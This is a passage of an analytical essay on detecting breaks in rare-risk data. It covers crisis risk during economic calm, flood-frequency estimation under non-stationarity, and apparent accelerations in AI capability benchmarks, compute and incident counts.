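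About 50 years of data could easily fail to reveal a separate process that produces crises. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer report in *Learning from History* (2018) that a typical OECD country has a banking crisis about once every 37 years. Suppose that crises arrive at that rate, each taking 3 points off growth for one quarter, and that the standard deviation of growth in ordinary quarters falls from 1 point to 0.5. The overall standard deviation of growth then falls by 46%, even though crises are as frequent and severe as before. The chance of no crisis in the next 24 years, the length of the calm from 1984 to 2007, is 52%.

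An economist looking back over those 24 years would see a real break in volatility and no crises. The break would be easy to confirm because each quarter provides evidence about ordinary variability, but 96 quarters provide very little evidence about an event that happens once in 37 years.

### How calm can encourage borrowing

In that example, the risk of a crisis is the same before and after the break. The economist Hyman Minsky thought that calm could raise the risk, because people who see little danger borrow more.

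Banks' own safety rules can have this effect. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and limits its holdings so that a two-standard-deviation fall in prices would cost it no more than that. If the standard deviation is 5%, the bank can hold $100 billion of assets. If the standard deviation drops to 2.5%, the bank can hold $200 billion, and a 5% fall in prices would then cost it all of its capital instead of half.

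Danielsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in records from 60 countries, which go back as far as 1800 and include 259 banking crises. They compared each country's annual stock market volatility with a trend estimated only from earlier data. The level of volatility did not predict crises once they controlled for other factors such as inflation and government debt, but several years of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest when they averaged over the previous five years. Given a random year in which a crisis began and a random year in which none did, low volatility alone identifies the crisis year about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In smaller datasets covering recent decades, low volatility was also followed by unusually high lending and by banks holding more assets for each dollar of their own capital.

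However, the effect is absent before 1914, which the researchers explain by the minor role of stock markets at the time. It also disappears with a different list of crises, which covers only 24 countries from 1967 to 2006. They attribute this to the smaller sample, since their usual list gives no significant result for those countries and years either.

The study also measures the volatility of stock markets, not of output, which limits its relevance to the Great Moderation. Across the countries in the study, average stock market volatility was higher in 1985–2006 than in any of the earlier periods compared. The study supports the general claim that calm can encourage risky borrowing, but it doesn't show that steadier economic growth caused the 2008 crisis.

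Economists disagree about whether the long calm helped cause the crisis. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues cite several who think it made people overconfident and led them to take on too much debt. John Taylor instead blames the Federal Reserve for departing from its usual rules from 2003 onward. On his account, the calm might have continued if the Fed had kept to those rules.

### Long safe periods in other technologies

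The same mistake is possible with any technology whose everyday faults become rarer. Suppose a payment network fails for an hour every month. Shops keep cash, and their staff know how to work without the network. After an upgrade, it fails for an hour only once in ten years, so shops stop keeping cash and new employees never learn to work without it. The average time lost to failures has fallen by more than 99%. But a week-long failure would now do much more harm than before the upgrade, and we can't estimate how likely one is from the record of one-hour failures.

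A fall in everyday faults is evidence of a lower risk of disaster when the two have the same causes. If worn parts cause both small leaks and explosions in a chemical plant, better maintenance should reduce both. If an explosion requires several safety systems to fail at once, a decline in small leaks is much weaker evidence that explosions have become less likely. An analyst therefore needs to know how a disaster would happen before treating a long decline in minor faults as evidence about its risk.

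The analyst should also measure how much more people have come to rely on the technology. Before 2008, borrowing statistics were more useful for this purpose than the steady growth figures. For the payment network, the equivalent would be the share of shops that could still trade for a week without it. Ten quiet years are reassuring if that share has stayed the same, but if it has fallen from 90% to 10%, the worst case may have become much worse over those years.

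## Flood estimation after the stationarity assumption was challenged

Engineers who design levees and bridges also have to decide how far to trust old flood records. They have one advantage over the economists of 2007 because they can often name and measure what might have changed the flooding, such as a new dam, a spreading city or a warmer atmosphere. But hydrologists have argued since 2008 about when such a cause justifies replacing the historical frequency of floods.

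### How engineers estimate a 100-year flood

Many river gauges have only a few decades of measurements, so engineers have to extrapolate to estimate the 100-year flood. Blum (2019) divides the usual method into four steps: select the data, select a type of probability distribution, estimate its parameters and calculate the flood with the desired probability.

The US federal guidelines, known as Bulletin 17C, specify how to do this. England, Cohn and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, require at least 10 years of records. The engineer takes the largest flow in each year, converts it to a logarithm and fits a log-Pearson Type III distribution, which resembles a bell curve but can be lopsided. The estimate is then

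log of the 100-year flood = average of the logs + K × standard deviation of the logs.

The natural log of a river's 100-year flood can be estimated as the average log of its annual peaks plus K standard deviations. K depends on how lopsided the distribution of logs is, and equals 2.33 for a bell curve. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) gives the example of the Rabbit River in Michigan, which has 55 annual peaks from 1966 to 2020. Their logs have an average of 6.54 and a standard deviation of 0.53, and K is about 2.97. The sum is about 8.11, which corresponds to a 100-year flood of 3,345 cubic feet per second, almost five times a typical year's peak.

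This calculation gives a flood in 1966 the same weight as one in 2020, so it assumes that both came from the same distribution and that future floods will too. Even if that is true, the estimate is imprecise. With the same spread and a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval from 55 years of data runs from about 24% below the estimate to 31% above it.

If the annual probability p is constant, the chance of at least one such flood in T years is

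1 − (1 − p)^T.

A 100-year flood has a 26% chance of occurring within 30 years. If its annual probability doubles to 2%, the chance rises to 45%.

The annual probability of a 100-year flood can double without anyone being able to tell from the river's flow record. If the logs of annual peak flows follow a bell curve, their average has to rise by only 0.27 standard deviations, which on a river as variable as the Rabbit River means floods about 16% larger. To detect that shift with 80% power, a Chow test for a break at a date chosen in advance would need more than 400 years of data, half from before the change and half from after.

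### The physical case against stationarity

In 2008, the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues wrote in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Their argument relied more on physics than on flood records. A warmer atmosphere holds more water, and warming also affects how much precipitation falls as snow and how intense rainfall is. They concluded that the probabilities of river flows must be changing, even in remote places where people have not altered the land.

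The National Academies' *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) had already attributed the persistence of the stationarity assumption to short records, the lack of a formal alternative and institutions' adherence to standard guidelines. These reasons had little to do with evidence that the assumption was true.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) argue in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* that climate change differs from earlier disturbances. Hydrologists had long adjusted their estimates for dams, drained land and growing cities. They could learn what a city does to a river by studying other rivers, and check their methods against past floods. But they have no second Earth on which to test the effect of greenhouse gases, and that effect develops too slowly for planners to observe it clearly before they have to act.

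### Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's defense

In *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014), Montanari and Koutsoyiannis replied that stationarity is "immortal". They objected that people were confusing change with non-stationarity, since a river's flow can vary enormously while the probabilities of different flows stay fixed. In a non-stationary model, those probabilities follow a definite function of time. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argued that engineers who don't know that function have no non-stationary model to use and should treat unpredictable change as extra randomness.

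In one example, a river's yearly flow varies randomly around an average that is itself random. If each source of variation has a standard deviation of 10, the flow has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 in every year. The process is stationary even though the average keeps changing.

This example works because the average is new every year. If the average instead stays the same for about 50 years at a time, the process can still be stationary over thousands of years, but a levee that lasts 50 years will face only one or two of those averages. Its designers need to know the current average. A distribution that covers all of them is right only if the designers can't tell which one applies.

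Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's practical argument is harder to answer. Like discarding old data, fitting the right trend reduces bias but makes the estimates vary more by chance, in this case because the model has more parameters. If the trend comes from unreliable projections, both bias and variance can increase. They accept non-stationary models when engineers know how a river basin has changed, for example from records of how much of it is urban. They are much more skeptical of using climate models to set design standards.

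In their 2015 rejoinder, Milly and colleagues agreed that every useful model has a random part that can be stationary, and they called some of the dispute semantic. They also found it inconsistent that some critics suggested keeping a stationary model while allowing for greater uncertainty in the future, because a distribution that widens over time is non-stationary by definition.

Milly and colleagues added that no model is perfectly reliable, even for a change as familiar as urban growth, so flaws in climate models do not justify ignoring climate change. Planners can use projections as scenarios to find out where a water system would fail, without giving each scenario a probability. But Milly and colleagues did not claim to have found a replacement for stationarity. They said they did not want to design anything from climate models alone, and they acknowledged that abandoning established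 methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failures.

### Long-term persistence

Other critics, including Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn, emphasized long-term persistence, the tendency of wet years to cluster with wet years and dry years with dry years, sometimes for decades. A stationary river with this property produces long runs that look like trends or breaks. Hydrologists describe the strength of the persistence with a number H:

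standard error of the average = standard deviation / n^(1 − H).

For independent years, H is 0.5 and the formula gives the usual square root of n. If H is 0.7, a 100-year record determines the average only about as precisely as 16 independent years would. A Chow test at the midpoint of such a record, with the usual threshold of 3.84, would indicate a break about 28% of the time even if none had occurred.

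Milly and colleagues concede that once hydrologists allow for persistence, data alone can hardly ever rule out stationarity. But unlike their critics, they argue that planners should worry about missing a real trend as well as about false alarms, because physics gives a reason to expect a trend. In Bayesian terms, they start with a high prior probability of change, which an inconclusive test should barely reduce.

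Even when some change is likely, it can be unclear what the change will be. In *If precipitation extremes are increasing, why aren't floods?*, Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018) report that extreme rainfall has increased as temperatures have risen, but flood magnitudes have tended to fall. Dennis Lettenmaier also co-wrote the 2008 paper. Frequent floods have become smaller, while very rare ones have become larger. Inferring flood trends from rainfall would therefore have been wrong for frequent floods, and the trend in frequent floods would have been a poor guide to the rare ones that levees are built to stop.

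### What it costs to fit a trend

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, revisited three published examples of non-stationary flood estimates: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals and examined how much the estimates depended on the choice of model. They concluded that choosing a model only by its fit to the data adds so much uncertainty that the non-stationary estimates may be no more accurate or credible than the stationary ones. Like Slater and colleagues, they want a plausible cause before anyone uses a non-stationary model, and they add that the cause must hold for the whole life of the structure. Otherwise, they prefer a stationary model that properly allows for uncertainty and persistence.

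With 50 independent years of data, a straight-line trend estimates the level at the end of the record with twice the standard error of a plain average, and the level 30 years later with about four times the standard error. Even if the trend is real and continues, the line gives a better estimate than the plain average only if the total rise over the 50 years exceeds about half a standard deviation.

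A rise just below that limit can still be dangerous. By the end of the record, a 100-year flood estimated from the plain average would have an annual probability of almost 1.9% rather than 1%. The engineer would underestimate the risk by nearly half, yet fitting a trend would, on average, make the estimate of the river's level worse.

The form of the trend can matter even more than its size. At a gauge on the South Branch Two Rivers in Minnesota, the annual peaks from 1929 to 2020 can be described as either a steady rise or a single jump. USGS calculates a 100-year flood for 2020 of 9,462 cubic feet per second assuming the steady rise and 5,287 assuming the jump. Floods increased under both descriptions, so an engineer needs to know more than that to choose which figure to build for.

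### A test on 1,250 American rivers

Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested these methods on 1,250 records of annual peak flows in the United States. They fitted log-Pearson Type III models to the first half of each record and compared the models' predictions with the second half.

They compared a stationary model with two models that fitted a trend to the first half. The non-stationary model continued that trend throughout the second half. The other, which they call an updated stationary model, held the parameters at the values they had reached by the end of the first half, on the assumption that conditions have changed and will now stay as they are.

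The Rabbit River is an example of how much these assumptions can matter. The first two estimates below are from USGS, and the third extends the USGS trend for another 30 years.

| Assumption | 100-year flood, cubic feet per second |
|---|---|
| The whole record represents the future | 3,345 |
| Conditions stay as they were in 2020 | 3,966 |
| The trend continues until 2050 | About 5,300 |

Across the 1,250 records, the stationary model gave the best predictions overall, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. But where physical changes in the river basin had affected the first half of the record, the updated stationary model was strongly preferable to both alternatives. The trend was useful for estimating how much the river had already changed, but assuming it would continue made predictions worse.

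*Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference version, used a different set of 1,548 records. In about 70% of the records with a trend, the stationary model predicted the second half better than the non-stationary one, but the non-stationary model always did better when those records were longer than 55 years. It also improved markedly when the researchers identified changing rivers by the share of rainfall that ran off the land, a measure of the physical process, instead of by trends in the floods.

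These tests are good evidence against casually extending trends, but they are less informative about the worst floods. If the second half of a record is 35 years long, it has a 30% chance of containing at least one 100-year flood, so most of the evidence concerns smaller floods. The tests also can't show how the methods will perform if the effect of climate change grows well beyond what these records contain.

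Rare events remain difficult to estimate in more recent research. In *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, Berton and Rahmani (2025) studied 84 US gauges with more than a century of data each. Where they found a break, they split the record and fitted each part separately. This made estimates more reliable up to the 25-year flood, which is well short of the usual design standard.

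Combining data from nearby sites can recover some of the lost precision. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) compared three models of extreme rainfall on the western Gulf Coast. A non-stationary model fitted to each station separately made the worst predictions on held-out data. A non-stationary model that pooled data across stations did much better, but it performed only about as well as a pooled stationary model, so including a trend did not noticeably improve the predictions.

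### Flood guidance today

Bulletin 17C asks US federal agencies to use its flood estimation method in all water planning, but explicitly excludes rivers appreciably altered by reservoirs, changes in the basin or non-stationarity. According to USGS, the bulletin gives no guidance on how to include non-stationarity. USGS also reports little consensus among researchers on whether to use a different method, or which one.

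USGS tested a simple regression method for estimating floods under changing conditions, using 153 gauges with significant trends or breaks in nine north-central states. The method's assumptions held at 137 of them. Allowing for change mostly raised the estimated 100-year flood in Minnesota, Iowa, Illinois and the eastern Dakotas, but lowered it in Montana, Wisconsin and the western Dakotas. A single national correction for climate change would therefore have moved many of the estimates in the wrong direction. USGS describes the analysis as a screening exercise that does not replace the states' published figures.

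The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration planned its new national rainfall atlas, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first allows for trends in past measurements, and the second uses climate models to adjust the estimates for the future. Engineers can therefore see how much of an estimate comes from observed change and how much from projections.

British guidance is also provisional. For river floods, practitioners can consult the Environment Agency's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation*. For rainfall, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non stationarity in UK flooding* proposes a scoping study of how to allow for non-stationarity and combine past trends with expected climate change.

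Some researchers want to derive future flood probabilities from the weather instead of from past floods. The hydrologist Sergiy Vorogushyn describes this approach in *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (European Geosciences Union, 2026). Climate models supply future temperatures and air pressure patterns, which they simulate fairly reliably. A statistical weather generator uses these to produce thousands of years of artificial daily weather, and a model of the river basin turns that weather into floods. Engineers can then count how often a flood of a given size occurs in the simulation. The method avoids the shortage of data, but its accuracy is limited by that of the models, and Vorogushyn says its robustness needs further evaluation.

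### Known causes and fitted trends

Hydrologists still disagree about when to replace the historical flood frequency, even though they have a measured physical cause and, on some rivers, more than a century of yearly data. They agree much more about rivers where they can identify a local cause. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis accept an adjustment for a growing city, Milly and colleagues regard such adjustments as routine, and the updated stationary model did best on rivers whose basins had physically changed.

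Even when the cause of a change is known, it is not enough to determine how much the rarest events have changed. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis for Urban Watersheds Using Open-Source Bayesian Software* (2026), by researchers at the US Army Corps of Engineers and elsewhere, examines Brays Bayou in Houston, where floods jumped in size around 1968, near the start of the city's most intensive growth. A stationary model puts the flood expected every two years at 346 cubic meters per second, while a model that accounts for the jump puts it at 511, or 48% higher. Their estimates of the 100-year flood are almost the same, at 993 and 996. The researchers think that paving over the basin made its response to storms more uniform, which raised small floods much more than large ones.

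The same paper shows why a trend needs a physical explanation as well as a good fit. At the O.C. Fisher Reservoir in west Texas, floods have become smaller since the 19th century. A wave-shaped trend fit the data best, but its cycle of 50 to 60 years matched no climate pattern known to the researchers. They instead chose a single downward step, which they attributed to spreading brush and groundwater pumping. This cut the estimated 100-year flood by 53%. The step is more credible than the wave because it has a physical explanation, but it only roughly describes the effect of brush, which spreads gradually. If the decline is temporary, a dam designed for the lower figure would be dangerously weak.

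AI is more like climate change than like a dam or a growing city, because people can see that the technology is changing but have no other worlds in which to observe its effect on the catastrophe rate. The updated stationary model is little help here because it needs recent observations of the event itself. Hydrologists have 30 new annual peaks to work with 30 years after a city expands, but so far there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a new rate. Estimating the rate from its causes, as in Vorogushyn's method, would require a model of how AI capabilities lead to catastrophes, and nobody has one nearly as well tested as the models that predict river flow from rainfall.

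## Breaks in measures of AI capability and computing power

There are no AI catastrophes to count, but researchers test the capabilities of each major new model. Several analysts have found breaks in the resulting series, all toward faster progress. They disagree about how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### How the two main series work

A single benchmark is useless for long-run trends, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. Ho and colleagues proposed a way around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As Epoch AI explains, the method stitches together about 40 benchmarks taken by about 200 models. Each model gets one capability number C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

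score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each added unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's running version of this calculation. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

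METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time).

The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. If a model's curve gives an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, its time horizon is one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

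### The bend in 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested the ECI for a break. The data covered 149 models released over four years, but the test used only 17 points, one for each time the best score rose. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 dates and found that 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. METR's series showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

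Epoch AI calculates a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the bend over a single straight line. Someone who initially gave the bend a 50% chance should raise that to 85%, and someone who started at 10% should raise it to 39%.

Searching for the date of a bend makes it easier to find one by chance. Epoch AI's measures of fit imply an F statistic of about 10 for the bend. With 17 data points, the 5% threshold would be 4.6 if the date had been chosen in advance. After a rough correction for searching the middle 80% of the series, an F statistic this large would occur about 4% of the time in a series with no bend, if the errors were independent. They aren't quite independent, because each record score has to beat the last one. The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the old pace.

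The index probably does bend, but the result is only just significant. Epoch AI compared the bend only with a straight line, so the test could not distinguish a sudden break from a gradual acceleration.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code.

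| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace for one kind of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
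| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b exp(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

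To avoid favoring curves just because they had more parameters, the analysts scored each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and measuring the errors again, until no later data remained. They had decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as the main criterion. They also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve scored best.

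Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models were better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well on any one measure, so it is unclear from the data whether progress moved to a new constant pace or is still speeding up. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

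Scoring on later data also can't correct for choosing the candidates with hindsight. By April 2026 forecasters knew that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 would probably not have proposed a separate line for them. Economists who chose to test for a break in 1974 had the same benefit of hindsight.

The single line fit best on WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch AI also notes that the benchmark covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a test on it has little statistical power to detect a break.

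### A break before its supposed cause

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. This was five months after the best estimate for the break in the ECI and after the end of the 90% interval, so reasoning models can't have caused the acceleration.

Part of this gap may come from the method, because Epoch AI's December test required its two lines to meet. If progress actually jumped and then followed a steeper line, that line, extended backwards, would cross the old one before the jump, and the test would put the break where they cross. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points per year, a jump of only 3 points would make the estimated date five months too early.

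Some of the acceleration seems to predate reasoning models, though. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and an improved version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Six weeks later, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 5 points higher. Epoch AI notes that several changes came at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Any of them could have started earlier.

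### Units and stitched tests

A more basic weakness of the index is that its S-shaped formula determines what counts as an equal step. Stretching the ECI scale by a factor of 1.85 below 127, roughly the best score in April 2024, would remove the bend without changing any model's rank. The benchmark scores are evidence for the original scale over the stretched one only if all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in difficulty and slope, and there is no strong reason to expect that.

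The apparent size of a jump in time horizons also depends on the unit of measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That increase was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

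In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original estimates, the best models' time horizons rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, so the distortion falls in the same years in which analysts see a break. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth is exponential.

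Errors in the human times are less of a worry for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but one that grows with the length of the task would. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check with the public data.

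The ECI and METR's series are not fully independent evidence, because they rate many of the same models, draw on overlapping kinds of benchmark, and both join easier tests to harder ones. If the harder tests separate similar models more sharply, and the statistics don't fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to accelerate when models move from the easier tests to the harder ones. Many of the harder mathematics and programming tests appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, so this flaw could produce an apparent acceleration in both series in 2024. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, shows no such acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation but also with Epoch AI's.

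Extrapolating the ECI at 8 points a year from early 2024 would still have produced forecasts that were too low ever since, whatever the points mean. The objections apply to the stronger claim that AI capability in general began to improve twice as fast.

### Answers that a computer can check

The gains on Epoch AI's three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated.

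METR's latest update includes tasks that require more judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes capabilities as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on a task set that now includes much longer work. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on such tasks, but without a long series of earlier scores, they can't show whether that ability has started growing faster.

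*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the ECI with those companies observe in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the detection of a break, because growth in both series would change at the same time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmarks implied. This difference in growth matters more for detecting a break, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

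### A second acceleration in 2025 and 2026

METR's own series became hard to use just as the question of a second break arose. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 15 months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

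The main evidence for a second break is internal data from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining this data, including scores for unreleased models, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published case relies largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimates, which compare the pace of model improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

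| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The earlier period begins at about the time of Epoch AI's break, so this acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15, close to Epoch AI's slope after April 2024, although the two indices are not identical. Two accelerations in a row are consistent with either a smoothly accelerating curve or two separate breaks.

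The estimate depends on a handful of recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay thinks a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Another year of data would probably settle the question, because if the index gained 29 points in the past year, a pure jump implies a gain of about 15 next year and a pure change of slope implies another 29.

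The cause of the acceleration matters even more for extrapolation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with research, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the pace could keep rising, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Hansen says a forecaster needs this kind of causal account after finding a break. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the strongest part of the argument.

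### How soon a change of pace would show

Ho and colleagues also simulated benchmark data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Epoch AI reports that their method reliably detected the change within two to three months. Detecting a doubling of the catastrophe rate with 80% power would take about 450 years. The early warning from benchmarks would therefore be valuable if a break in capability foreshadowed one in catastrophes.

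Real breaks have taken longer to establish. Epoch AI reported the April 2024 break 20 months after its estimated date, partly because nobody had run the test sooner. The simulation has a single clean break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. New records in the ECI data came about once every three months, so two or three months may contain only one. If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the best model after three months would be 3.75 points above the old trend. The interval for the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in the December 2025 data, is almost 7 points wide. A single surprising release is therefore weak evidence of a break, though scores from many models would help.

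### Computing power

Estimates of computing power can show growth slowing while a measure of capability shows faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 in August 2025. On those figures, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but only 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the ECI's rate of increase nearly doubled in 2024.

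More efficient training methods could explain how capability growth sped up while growth in training compute slowed. Epoch AI says that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If that rate had stayed constant, effective compute, which adjusts for these efficiency gains, would have grown about 27-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 10-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If capability tracked the logarithm of effective compute, its growth would then have slowed by almost a third. Since measured capability growth sped up instead, either efficiency improved faster than before or the compute estimates are misleading.

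*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, argues that companies found methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that raised capability using only a fraction of total training compute. Lorica reports that, at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration.

The compute estimates are mostly outsiders' guesses. Epoch AI's data give GPT-5 a plausible range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and GPT-4 a range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The apparent slowdown also depends on the choice of developer. It is sharp between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, but small if one tracks the largest training run in the data, whoever ran it. The same data put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which implies growth of about 3.9-fold a year since GPT-4, not far below the earlier rate.

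A single series can appear to slow down on one scale and speed up on another. Suppose the computing power of the AI chips sold each year is 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units over four years. It grows sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, so growth slows after the second year on a logarithmic scale. In plain units, the yearly increase rises from 5 to 9 to 22.5, and a test for a break in the slope could find an acceleration.

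An analyst who looks at all these charts before choosing a measure can therefore report a break in either direction. The defensible approach is to decide beforehand which quantity matters for the danger in question. Capability is the relevant measure if the concern is what a single system could do, such as help someone design a pathogen. Computing power is a better measure if the concern is how many systems are running at once, and in that case installed capacity matters more than growth in new sales.

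## AI incident records and changes in harm per use

Capability scores can reveal a change within months, but they don't measure harm. Records of AI incidents do, and incidents are common enough to analyze statistically. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, logged 233 incidents in 2024, or about 19 a month. If incidents arrived independently and their rate doubled, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change from a single month's count 97% of the time, whereas detecting a doubling of the catastrophe rate would take centuries. Interpreting a change in the number of incidents is much harder than detecting it.

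### Incident counts since 2024

The database logged 362 incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over six months, almost as many as the other database logged in all of 2025. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

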